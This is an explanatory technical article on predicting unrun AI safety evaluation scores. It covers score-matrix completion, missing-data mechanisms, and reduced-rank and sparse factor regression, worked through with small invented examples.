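# Predicting the Results of Safety Evaluations That Were Never Run on an AI Model

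## The gaps in the table of models and evaluations

Developers and independent testers judge AI models by running evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks marked to give a score. Evaluations run on many models are called benchmarks. The published scores form a score matrix, a table with one row per AI model, one column per evaluation, and a score in each cell where somebody has measured and reported one. Most cells are empty. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks and filled 23.3% of the table.

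Suppose a developer releases a new model and publishes a handful of scores, but nobody has run a particular safety evaluation on it. Anyone can look up some facts about the model without testing it, such as who made it, when, how large it is and how it was trained. Statisticians call these facts features. How well can the known scores and features, together with the rows of older models, predict the missing result? The unknown score is called the response, and filling its cell with a predicted value is called imputation.

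Researchers use "benchmark prediction" for two tasks, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how many of the test's questions the model has answered. In query-efficient evaluation, the model answers a few questions and a predictor estimates its score on the whole test. In score completion, the model has answered none, so the prediction has to come from its results on other tests and other models' results on the missing one. Even a few answers help a great deal. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that one method estimated scores on a 14,000-question knowledge test from 100 questions with an error of about 2%. But getting those answers requires access to the model and a working copy of the test. Predicting the result of a safety evaluation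 that was never run is score completion, which is the subject of what follows.

A filled-in score is still a guess based on the other scores in the table. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which fills score matrices with a pretrained neural network, describes the exercise as "not a new evaluation of generated answers". Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly caution that their predictor estimates the score the public record would suggest, and that this record mixes scores from different testers, prompts and settings.

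### Two kinds of safety evaluation

Safety evaluations test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these two kinds of evaluation.

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures which harmful tasks a model can do. For example, *CyberGym* (2025) gives an AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps) a description of a software vulnerability and the code from before it was fixed. The agent must then write a test that triggers the vulnerability. The collection contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects.

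A behavioural safety evaluation measures what a model tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues called these "alignment evaluations", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "propensity". *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, and records whether they refuse. The boundary between behavioural and capability evaluations is a little blurred in practice. A jailbroken model must also complete the task competently to score highly on AgentHarm, so the score mixes willingness with skill.

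### Why anyone would predict a safety result

Cost is the obvious reason for the gaps. Hugging Face puts a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose agents, at up to $2,829, and a full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate research papers, at about $9,500. One run is also weak evidence, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Repeating every run eight times would raise the cost of one comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks from $40,000 to roughly $320,000. Dangerous-capability evaluations built on long agent tasks have the same cost structure, though none of these examples is a safety evaluation. Such tests are also hard to shorten. Running only a subset of tasks cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 or more for plain question-and-answer tests.

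Developers also have many more models to test than they release. During training they save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and test them to track progress. The Pythia project, an open study of training, published 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, so any one evaluation could be run on 2,464 checkpoints.

The number of models grows again after release. Public repositories host millions of models, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and a substantial share are modified versions of a fairly small number of originals. No mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates these versions before people use them, so predictions would be most useful here. Copying the original model's safety score to a modified version can be badly wrong, because even small changes can remove safety training. The same paper cites work in which this took a few hundred training examples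 and a few hundred dollars. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that every release carry a notice confining its safety results to the exact version tested.

Limited access also leaves gaps in the table. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators often can only send a model questions and read its answers, with days rather than weeks to do it. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) found that most third-party evaluators still could not access developers' live internal systems. Evaluators can make predictions from published scores without anyone's permission.

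A predicted capability score can be too low or too high, and the consequences differ. Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction for evaluations, between false negatives, which miss a dangerous capability, and false positives, which overestimate the danger. Shevlane and colleagues want worrying results to delay or pause a training run, or to count against releasing the model. If people rely on a prediction that is far too low, none of that happens, and a dangerous model reaches the public without the test that would have caught it. If the prediction is far too high, the developer loses some time and pays for an evaluation that turns out reassuring. The usual accuracy measures, such as the median absolute error (the median size of the gap between predicted and true scores), treat both errors alike.

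The Singapore Consensus warns that most AI risk evaluations are biased towards underestimating worst-case risks. The measured scores may therefore understate those risks, and a predictor fitted to them will reproduce any such bias.

Regulators already accept a rough version of this inference. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must normally have outsiders evaluate their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model is exempt if its developer can show that it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly by showing that the two perform comparably on benchmarks.

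### Factors, loadings and rank

Prediction across a score matrix works only if the columns have something in common. A very small table shows what that means.

| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Model C | 4 | 8 | ? |

The score on evaluation 2 is always twice the score on evaluation 1, and the score on evaluation 3 is three times the score on evaluation 1. If model C follows this pattern, its missing score must be 12.

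The scores can also be computed from one hidden number per model, 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. This hidden number is called a factor. Each evaluation multiplies it by a fixed amount, 1, 2 or 3, called the evaluation's loading on that factor. The loading measures how strongly the evaluation's score changes when the factor does. Multiplying model C's factor, 4, by evaluation 3's loading, 3, again gives 12. Doubling every factor value and halving every loading would give the same table, so the scale of a factor is arbitrary. The rank of a matrix is the number of factors needed to reproduce it, so this table has rank one.

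Now add a fourth evaluation, unrelated to the others.

| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 | Evaluation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Model C | 4 | 8 | 12 | ? |

One factor can no longer reproduce the table, because model B does better than model A on the first three evaluations and much worse on the fourth. The table needs a second factor, with a loading of zero on evaluations 1 to 3, so model C's scores on those three carry no information about its second factor. The table has rank two whether the gap is filled with 0, 50 or 100. The assumption of low rank fixed the earlier gap at exactly 12, but it does not narrow down this one. A statistician could fill the gap with the column's average, 4, but would write the same number for any new model, however good or bad the model is.

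*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often 21 models refused harmless requests (over-refusal) and how often they complied with harmful ones (harmful compliance). The correlation between the two rates was −0.032, on a scale where −1 and 1 mean a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Over-refusal was therefore no help in predicting harmful compliance, although cautious models might be expected to over-refuse more and comply less. With only 21 models, the data are also consistent with a moderate true correlation of around 0.4 in either direction. Some third column in the table might also predict either rate.

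### The singular value decomposition

Real scores never line up as neatly as 2, 4, 6. Sportisse, Boyer and Josse (2018), in *Imputation and low-rank estimation with Missing Non At Random data*, write the standard assumption as a low-rank table plus random noise. The task is then to find the few factors underneath the noise, and the usual tool is the singular value decomposition, or SVD. It splits any complete table into a sum of rank-one tables like the toy example, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest:

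$$x_{ij} = d_1 u_{i1} v_{j1} + d_2 u_{i2} v_{j2} + d_3 u_{i3} v_{j3} + \dots$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on evaluation $j$, $u_{i1}$ is the model's value on factor 1, and $v_{j1}$ is the evaluation's loading on that factor. The singular value $d_1$ is the size of factor 1's contribution to the whole table. For the three-column table with 12 filled in, $d_1$ is about 20.1 and every later singular value is zero. In a noisy table, the later values are small but not zero. Keeping only the first $r$ terms of the sum gives the rank-$r$ table closest to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. The analyst can choose $r$ by judgement, but it is better to hide some known scores and test which $r$ predicts them best.

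Zeng and Papailiopoulos applied the SVD to blocks of their matrix that had no gaps, after subtracting each benchmark's average. In a block of 42 models and four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90.4% of the variation and two for 97.6%. These figures are less striking than they sound, because four columns can contain at most four factors. In a block of 11 models and seven benchmarks, the figures were 78.2% and 91.2%. When they filled in the gaps and decomposed the whole matrix, the main factor ordered models by general capability, with frontier models at one end and small or old ones at the other. The next factor separated coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

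The SVD needs a complete table, but nobody has run every evaluation on every model. A common workaround is to fill each gap with a guess, such as the column average, then alternate between running the decomposition and replacing the guesses with the values from the low-rank table until the guesses barely change.

### Three reasons a cell can be empty

That procedure ignores how the gaps arose. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when statisticians can safely do this, and the three cases that grew out of his work are now standard. They concern the probability that a given cell is observed, called the observation probability or propensity score. We write $Y$ for the full table of scores, seen and unseen, and $M$ for the pattern of gaps.

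Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the gaps do not depend on any score, observed or not, that is, when $p(M \mid Y) = p(M)$. For example, if a server crash wipes the results of whichever evaluations were running, the surviving results are still representative as long as the scores had no bearing on which evaluations were running. If stronger models work longer on each task, a crash is more likely to wipe their results, and the gaps are no longer completely random.

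Scores are called missing at random (MAR), confusingly, when the gaps depend only on data that the analyst has: $p(M \mid Y) = p(M \mid Y_{\text{obs}})$, where $Y_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed part of the data. Suppose testers run an expensive evaluation mainly on large models, and the table records each model's size. Among models of the same size, the tested and the untested do not differ systematically, so an analysis can proceed if it takes size into account. This works only because the sizes are recorded. *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces, which does no harm if someone recorded the surface. The sizes of AI models are often undisclosed. Developers had disclosed them for only 25 of the 84 models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix. If size affects both the score and the decision to test, and nobody outside the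 company knows the size, the scores are missing not at random (MNAR), which is the last and worst category.

That category is called missing not at random (MNAR). The probability that a score is observed depends on the score itself, even after accounting for everything observed, and neither of the two simplifications above holds. For example, a developer might run a safety evaluation, get a bad result and leave it out of the announcement. The published scores in that column then make the models look better than they are. Sportisse and colleagues give a similar example from surveys, in which rich people prefer not to state their income.

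Rubin showed that a likelihood or Bayesian analysis can ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are missing at random and the process that makes the gaps shares no parameters with the process that makes the scores. Withholding bad results violates the first condition, and adding more scores selected in the same way would not make the data representative. *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* suggests finding out more about why the values are missing, or rerunning the analysis under several assumptions about them to see how much the answer changes.

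## Reduced-rank regression: predicting many scores from a model's features

Reduced-rank regression computes factors from a model's features, which are often known on the day of release, so it can predict scores for a model that nobody has tested. The singular value decomposition can't do this because it extracts factors from the scores themselves. The basic form of reduced-rank regression needs a complete table of scores for the older models. Versions that handle missing scores build on the same steps.

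Take $n$ models, $p$ features and $q$ evaluations, and subtract from every feature and every score its average over the models. The regression assumes that

$$Y = XC + E$$

Here $Y$ holds the scores and $X$ the features, each with one row per model. $C$ is a table of coefficients with $p$ rows and $q$ columns. The entry in row $k$ and column $j$ is the change in the score on evaluation $j$ when feature $k$ rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. $E$ is the part of the scores that the features don't explain. To predict a new model's scores, an analyst multiplies the model's row of features by the estimated $C$ and adds back the average scores.

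### One regression per evaluation

The ordinary way to estimate $C$ is least squares, which minimises the sum of squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, written $\|Y - XC\|_F^2$. The solution is

$$\hat C = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Column $j$ of $\hat C$ depends only on column $j$ of $Y$, so fitting all the evaluations together gives the same estimates as running $q$ separate regressions.

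An invented example with four models shows the calculation. Each model had either high (+1) or low (−1) training compute, and either had safety training (+1) or did not (−1). Scores are given in points above or below the column's average, and a higher safety score means safer behaviour.

| | Compute | Safety training | Coding benchmark | Maths benchmark | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
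| Model 1 | +1 | +1 | +5 | +3 | +3 |
| Model 2 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +5 | −3 |
| Model 3 | −1 | +1 | −5 | −3 | +1 |
| Model 4 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 | −1 |

Each combination of features occurs once, which makes the design orthogonal: the two features are uncorrelated, so neither affects the estimate for the other. A feature's coefficient is then half the gap between the average score of the +1 models and that of the −1 models. On the coding benchmark the high-compute models average +4 and the low-compute models −4, so the coefficient is 4. Doing the same for every cell gives

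$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is compute and the bottom row is safety training. Compute affects only the two capability benchmarks, and safety training affects only the safety evaluation. Every fitted score differs from the actual score by exactly one point.

Each of the two 4s in the top row is estimated from four noisy scores. If coding and maths respond to compute in the same way, and their noise is independent, an analyst could average the two columns first and estimate the effect from eight scores, which would halve the variance. Separate regressions can't pool the scores like this. In *Principal Component-Guided Sparse Reduced-Rank Regression*, Goto, Yuki and colleagues (2026) write that when the responses are correlated, each separate regression overfits its own response, the coefficients become more variable and the predictions get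 worse. The problem grows with the table. With 30 features and 40 evaluations, an analyst has to estimate 1,200 coefficients from only a few dozen leading models.

### Restricting the rank

Reduced-rank regression adds the assumption that $C$ has rank at most $r$, where $r$ is smaller than both $p$ and $q$. Any such matrix is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one:

$$C = BA^\top, \qquad Y = (XB)A^\top + E$$

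$B$ has $p$ rows and $r$ columns, and multiplying $X$ by $B$ turns each model's features into $r$ factor values. $A$ has $q$ rows and $r$ columns and contains the loadings, which turn the factor values into scores. All 30 features can still matter for all 40 evaluations, but only through the $r$ factors.

$B$ and $A$ together contain $r(p+q)$ numbers, but not all of these are free, because many different pairs have the same product. For example, doubling every factor and halving every loading left the toy table unchanged. Removing this redundancy subtracts $r^2$ and leaves $r(p+q-r)$ free parameters, which is the count that *Integrative Multi-View Reduced-Rank Regression* (Li, Liu and Chen, 2018) gives. With 30 features, 40 evaluations and two factors, that is $2(30+40-2) = 136$ parameters instead of 1,200.

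The restriction applies to the effects of the features, not to the scores. If the evaluations share a factor that none of the recorded features predicts, such as an undisclosed improvement in training data, that factor stays in $E$ and this regression cannot use it.

Anderson (1951), in *Estimating Linear Restrictions on Regression Coefficients for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, derived maximum-likelihood estimates for coefficients of restricted rank and a test of whether the rank has a given value. Izenman (1975), in *Reduced-rank regression for the multivariate linear model*, related the problem to deciding how many principal components to keep. According to Greenberg and Avron (2025), in *Higher Order Reduced Rank Regression*, Izenman also named the method, and Davies and Tso later derived the projection solution described below.

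### Solving for the coefficients

Reduced-rank regression has an exact solution, even though restricting the rank usually makes a fitting problem hard. Wu and Pillow (2025) derive it from ordinary least squares in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, a tutorial for neuroscientists.

Let $\hat Y = X\hat C$ be the scores fitted by unrestricted least squares. The leftover part, $Y - \hat Y$, is uncorrelated with every feature, and therefore with anything of the form $XC$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared error of any candidate $C$ splits in two:

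$$\|Y - XC\|_F^2 = \|Y - \hat Y\|_F^2 + \|\hat Y - XC\|_F^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $C$. The best restricted $C$ is therefore the one whose predictions are closest to $\hat Y$, and the SVD gives the closest table of rank $r$. The calculation has three steps.

1. Run ordinary least squares to get $\hat C$ and the fitted scores $\hat Y$.
2. Apply the SVD to $\hat Y$ and collect the loadings of its $r$ largest factors as the columns of a matrix $V_r$.
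3. Project the least-squares coefficients onto those directions: $\hat C_r = \hat C V_r V_r^\top$.

The projected fit, $\hat Y V_r V_r^\top$, is the best rank-$r$ approximation to $\hat Y$. It also equals $X\hat C_r$, so its predictions are a linear function of the features. In the earlier notation, $B = \hat C V_r$ and $A = V_r$.

Wu and Pillow warn that applying the SVD directly to $\hat C$, instead of to the fitted scores, generally gives a different and worse answer. Coefficients depend on units, so recording a model's age in days instead of years makes its coefficients 365 times smaller, while the fitted scores stay the same.

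In the four-model example the shortcut happens to be harmless, because the features are uncorrelated and equally spread out. The singular values of $\hat C$ are $\sqrt{4^2+4^2} \approx 5.66$ and 2. Those of $\hat Y$ are twice as large, 11.31 and 4, with the same directions. The largest factor has loadings of 0.71 on coding, 0.71 on maths and 0 on the safety evaluation. Projecting onto it gives

$$\hat C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

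The capability coefficients are unchanged, but the effect of safety training has disappeared entirely. The predicted safety score for any new model is now the average, whether or not the model was trained for safety. Least squares would have predicted a score two points below average for a model without safety training.

The overall figures barely reflect the loss. The squared fitted scores sum to 144, of which the compute factor contributes 128, so the rank-one fit keeps 89%. The share of variation explained in the actual scores falls from 92% to 82% overall, but from 80% to zero in the safety column.

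*Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions* (Mukherjee and Zhu, 2011) reports the same result on a larger dataset. It has 56 observations from a simulated chemical reactor, with 22 features used to predict six properties of the polymer produced. Three of the properties were almost perfectly correlated, and one, the amount of long-chain branching, was only moderately related to the rest. Compared with separate regressions, reduced-rank regression cut the average prediction error from 0.50 to 0.34, but it raised the error for long-chain branching from 0.53 to 0.65. It usually selected only one or two factors, which mostly helped predict the three correlated properties.

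### Choosing the rank

Analysts usually choose $r$ by cross-validation. They divide the models into, say, five or ten groups, leave out each group in turn, fit the regression to the others at each candidate rank, and predict the scores of the models left out. They then pick the rank with the smallest total error, normally summed over every response, as in *Regularized Reduced Rank Regression for mixed predictor and response variables* (2025). With 39 capability benchmarks and one safety evaluation, the capability benchmarks will therefore largely determine the rank. A common variation, which takes the smallest rank whose error is within one standard error of the best, is even more likely to leave out a factor that reduces the total error only slightly.

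In *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010) replace the search with a threshold. They keep each factor whose singular value in $\hat Y$ is larger than noise alone would be likely to produce. If each score has independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and no feature is redundant, the largest singular value due to noise averages at most $\sigma(\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{q})$, so the threshold has to be above that.

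In the four-model example, the one-point misses give a $\sigma$ of about 2, because the fit estimates an average and two coefficients from the four scores in each column. The threshold is therefore at least $2(\sqrt2 + \sqrt3) \approx 6.3$. The compute factor, at 11.31, is above the threshold and the safety factor, at 4, is below it, so the rule selects rank one.

The safety factor could still improve predictions of the safety score. Suppose the true effects equal the estimated ones, and ignore the error in the averages, which is the same either way. Dropping the factor means predicting the average safety score for every model, which gives a squared error of $2^2 = 4$. Keeping both coefficients for the safety column gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/2$, or 2. Dropping the factor would reduce the error only if $\sigma$ were above 2.8. The rule is meant to avoid mistaking noise for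 a factor anywhere in the table, which is a stricter test than whether a factor improves one column.

No method of choosing the rank is fully dependable. *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Mallick, 2016) describes the choice as difficult even with few features and a large sample, mainly because rank can only be a whole number. *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection for Reduced-Rank Regression* (2022) states that the theoretical properties of the popular methods, including cross-validation, are largely unknown. An analyst predicting a safety score should at least check the held-out error for that score separately at every candidate rank.

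### Shrinking the coefficients

Restricting the rank does not solve the problem of correlated features, and the features of AI models are often correlated. Newer models tend to be larger and to have used more compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of release date, size and compute in a regression. Least squares can then produce huge coefficients of opposite sign, and so can reduced-rank regression.

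Ridge regression counters this with a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients. Mukherjee and Zhu combined it with the rank restriction and again found an exact solution:

$$\hat C_{r,\lambda} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y\, V_r V_r^\top$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $V_r$ now comes from the ridge fit. This is equivalent to adding $p$ imaginary models to the table, each with a single non-zero feature, $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and scores of zero. On the polymer data, adding the penalty lowered the average error to 0.26 and the error for long-chain branching to 0.39. Ridge regression with no rank restriction did almost as well, at 0.27 and 0.39, so most of the gain came from the ridge penalty.

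In the four-model example, a ridge penalty with $\lambda = 1$ multiplies every coefficient by 0.8, so the capability effects fall from 4 to 3.2 and the safety effect from 2 to 1.6. The penalty never shrinks an effect all the way to zero, even a small one.

A different penalty can lower the rank and shrink the coefficients at once. Yuan, Ekici and colleagues (2007), in *Dimension reduction and coefficient estimation in multivariate linear regression*, penalise the sum of the singular values of $C$, now usually called the nuclear norm:

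$$\min_C \; \tfrac12 \|Y - XC\|_F^2 + n\lambda \sum_k d_k(C)$$

In general, solving this requires an iterative algorithm. But Yuan and colleagues proved that soft-thresholding gives the solution when the features are uncorrelated and scaled so that $X^\top X = nI$, as they are for the four models. Soft-thresholding takes the SVD of $\hat C$, subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value, and replaces any negative result with zero. Reduced-rank regression uses hard-thresholding instead, which sets the small singular values to zero and leaves the large ones unchanged.

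With $\lambda = 2$, the singular values 5.66 and 2 become 3.66 and 0. The safety effect is gone again, and this time the capability effects shrink too, from 4 to about 2.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the singular values become 4.66 and 1, which shrinks the capability effects by 18% and the safety effect by half, because subtracting the same amount from every factor reduces a small factor proportionally more.

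Soft-thresholding can still improve overall accuracy. Yuan and colleagues simulated 200 datasets for each of several sets of true coefficients. For three of these sets, each dataset had eight features, eight responses and only 20 observations. The table gives the average error in the estimated coefficients.

| True coefficients | Separate regressions | Reduced rank | Nuclear norm | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
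| One strong factor | 6.31 | 2.42 | 2.20 | 4.36 |
| Three moderate factors | 6.31 | 6.14 | 3.02 | 3.72 |
| Eight equal factors | 6.31 | 6.97 | 2.97 | 2.46 |

Plain reduced-rank regression did well only when a single factor dominated. With three factors it barely improved on separate regressions, and with eight equal factors it did worse. The nuclear norm did much better than separate regressions in every case, although ridge beat it when there was no low-rank structure to exploit. In *Reduced rank regression via adaptive nuclear norm penalization*, Chen, Dong and Chan (2012) explain the difference between the two methods as a trade-off between bias and variance. Hard-thresholding, which reduced-rank regression uses, tends to have little bias but a lot of variance, while the nuclear norm's soft-thresholding accepts some bias to reduce the variance. They expect the nuclear norm to be more accurate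 when the features are highly correlated or the data very noisy, and reduced-rank regression to be more accurate when neither problem is severe.

Chen and colleagues also proposed a compromise that penalises small singular values heavily and large ones lightly. In the four-model example, it can leave singular values of 4.95 and 0, which keeps the capability effects almost unchanged, at 3.5, but removes the safety effect. The method is sensible in general because small factors are usually noise, but it is a poor choice for anyone mainly interested in a small factor.

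The strength of each penalty also has to be chosen by cross-validation, but She and Tran (2018) point out in *On Cross-validation for Sparse Reduced Rank Regression* that the same $\lambda$ can produce quite different regressions in different folds. In an example with the lasso, a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero, one value of $\lambda$ left from nine to sixteen nonzero coefficients, depending on which observations were held out. The total error then averages over regressions that are not really the same candidate. She and Tran suggest holding the factors fixed across the folds and refitting only the loadings.

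### Keeping a small safety factor

Raising the rank to two in the four-model example restores the safety effect completely, because reduced-rank regression on two features is then the same as least squares. In a large table, one more factor may not be enough, because the next largest could easily be another capability factor, like the one that separated coding from web search in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix. The analyst would then have to keep raising the rank until the safety factor appeared.

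Another remedy is to give errors on the safety evaluation more weight. The analyst multiplies the safety column by a number $w$, fits the regression, and then divides the predictions for that column by $w$. With $w = 2$ and soft-thresholding by 2, the weighting raises the safety factor's singular value to 4, soft-thresholding reduces it to 2, and dividing by $w$ leaves half the original safety effect. The capability effects shrink no more than before.

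If the fit is limited to one factor, though, reweighting only changes which effect it loses. With $w = 3$, the safety factor's singular value is 6, which exceeds 5.66, so the rank-one fit now keeps the safety effect and drops compute's effect on both capability benchmarks.

Standard choices of weights may not help. Many analysts divide each column by its standard deviation so that every evaluation counts equally. For the four models, a rank-one fit still captures the compute factor, because two benchmarks share it. The fit keeps 70% of the fitted sum of squares and none of the safety effect. With 20 such benchmarks instead of two, it would keep 96% and still none of the safety effect. Yuan and colleagues mention weighting by the inverse of the noise covariance, which gives precise evaluations more influence. If the safety evaluation is a short test with noisy scores, this lowers its weight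 further.

Both remedies increase the variance of the predictions. A larger $w$ multiplies the noise in the safety column along with the signal, so the shared factors start to fit that noise, and the capability predictions can get worse. A higher rank adds parameters; with 30 features and 40 evaluations, a third factor raises the count from 136 to 201.

Bunea and colleagues' error bound gives a rough idea of when an extra factor is worth having. Up to constants, and again with no redundant features, the expected squared error summed over the whole table is at most

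$$\sum_{k>r} d_k^2 \; + \; \sigma^2 r\,(p+q)$$

where the $d_k$ are the singular values of the true, noise-free predictions $XC$. The sum on the left is the signal in the discarded factors, and the other term is the noise let in by the factors that remain. Each added factor removes its own $d_k^2$ from the sum and adds $\sigma^2(p+q)$, which is $70\sigma^2$ here.

Suppose that safety training moves one evaluation by $b$ points either way and affects nothing else, and that half of 84 models have had it. Its factor contributes $84b^2$. Taking the constants as one, including the extra factor improves prediction only if $b$ is above about $0.9\sigma$. A separate regression for the safety column has 30 coefficients and adds $30\sigma^2$ of noise, so it improves prediction if $b$ is above about $0.6\sigma$. An analyst who already knew that safety training was the only feature that mattered for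 this evaluation would estimate a single coefficient, which would improve prediction even for an effect as small as $0.11\sigma$. Most of the noise added by keeping a small safety factor therefore comes from estimating coefficients that are really zero, which sparse versions of the regression try to identify.

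## Sparse factor regression: deciding which features and evaluations share a factor

Reduced-rank regression limits the number of factors, but it still gives every feature and every evaluation a weight on every factor. Estimating weights that should be zero adds noise, and this noise is worst when there are about as many features as models. An analyst who records one column for each developer and each training method could easily have 80 features for 84 models. Least squares would then reproduce the older scores almost exactly, including their noise. The reduced-rank fit would be little more than the SVD of those scores, and its coefficients would be close to useless for a new model.

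Sparse factor regression also assumes that most of the weights are zero, and estimates which ones are. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2012), in *Joint variable and rank selection for parsimonious estimation of high-dimensional matrices*, count $r(|J| + q - r)$ free parameters when only $|J|$ of the features matter. If 5 of 30 features matter for 40 evaluations, two factors need $2(5+40-2) = 86$ parameters. Restricting only the rank would leave 136, and using only the 5 features without restricting the rank would leave 200.

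### Where the zeros can go

The coefficient matrix is still the product $BA^\top$. Each column of $B$ holds the weights that combine the features into one factor, and each row of $A$ holds one evaluation's loadings. There are three common places to look for zeros.

| Kind of sparsity | What becomes zero | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Row sparsity | A feature's weights in every factor | $\lambda \sum_k \lVert b_k \rVert_2$ |
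| Sparse recipes | Single feature weights within a factor | $\lambda \sum_{k,h} \lvert B_{kh} \rvert$ |
| Sparse loadings | Single loadings, or all the loadings of one evaluation | $\lambda \sum_{j,h} \lvert A_{jh} \rvert$ |

Here $\lVert b_k \rVert_2$ is the length of row $k$ of $B$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Unlike the ridge penalty, these penalties subtract a roughly fixed amount from the size of each weight or the length of each row, so small weights and short rows become zero.

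Row sparsity favours features that affect many evaluations. In the four-model example, compute's row of coefficients has length 5.66 and safety training's has length 2. A penalty that shortens each row by 2 removes safety training from the regression, because safety training affects only one column.

Dropping features also does nothing about the loadings. Up to constants, the error bound that Bunea and colleagues derive for rank and row sparsity together is

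$$\sigma^2 r \left( q + |J| \log \frac{p}{|J|} \right)$$

The logarithm appears because we don't know in advance which features matter. With 5 relevant features out of 30, the total is about $98\sigma^2$, compared with $140\sigma^2$ for the rank restriction alone. Most of the $98\sigma^2$ comes from the 80 loadings. When a table has more evaluations than features, any large further reduction has to come from sparse loadings.

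In *Sparse Multivariate Factor Regression*, Kharratzadeh and Coates (2015) penalise both the recipes and the loadings. They add a ridge penalty on the recipes because two lasso penalties alone do not give separate control over recipes and loadings. Rescaling a factor lowers one lasso penalty and raises the other without changing any prediction.

Luo and Qi (2015) note in *Signal extraction approach for sparse multivariate response regression* that the same coefficient matrix splits into recipes and loadings in infinitely many ways. Mixing two factors produces another split and can make zero entries nonzero. If no factor is redundant, though, the same features enter no factor and the same evaluations load on no factor in every split.

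### Fitting one layer at a time

The usual way to settle the ambiguity is to require uncorrelated factors and perpendicular loadings, as in the SVD. *TARO*, a method for microbiome data, follows earlier work in avoiding the joint problem, which it describes as notoriously intractable. *Sequential Co-Sparse Factor Regression* (2017) introduced the alternative of fitting one factor at a time. Each layer consists of a recipe $u$, loadings $v$ and a size $d$, and solves

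$$\min_{d,u,v} \; \frac{1}{2n}\|Y - d\,Xuv^\top\|_F^2 + \lambda\, d\, \|u\|_1 \|v\|_1$$

where $\|u\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $u$. The product $d\|u\|_1\|v\|_1$ is also the sum of the absolute values of the layer's coefficients, so a single penalty makes both the recipe and the loadings sparse. Mishra, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Co-sparse Factor Regression*, set out a version that also handles yes-or-no outcomes and counts. For ordinary scores the procedure is as follows.

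1. Start from a rough estimate of the loadings, for example from reduced-rank regression.
2. Hold the loadings fixed and update the recipe with the lasso, which sets small weights to zero.
3. Hold the recipe fixed and update the loadings in the same way. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.
4. Subtract the layer's predictions from the scores, and fit the next layer to what is left. Stop when a new layer has size zero.

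In the four-model example, take $\lambda = 0.5$ and start from the loadings of the largest factor, 0.71 on coding, 0.71 on maths and 0 on the safety evaluation. The first recipe contains only compute. The layer's coefficients are 3.5 on each capability benchmark, half a point below the least-squares value of 4. Subtracting the layer leaves coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for compute, and 0, 0 and 2 for safety training. The second layer ignores the two 0.5s, which are no larger than the penalty, and links only safety training to only the safety evaluation. A third layer would have size zero, so the procedure stops with

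$$\hat C = \begin{pmatrix} 3.5 & 3.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Least squares already gave zeros in the same places, but only because the noise in the example was tidy. If compute had appeared to change the safety score by 0.3 points, least squares and rank-two reduced-rank regression would both have kept the 0.3, while the layered fit would still have set it to zero.

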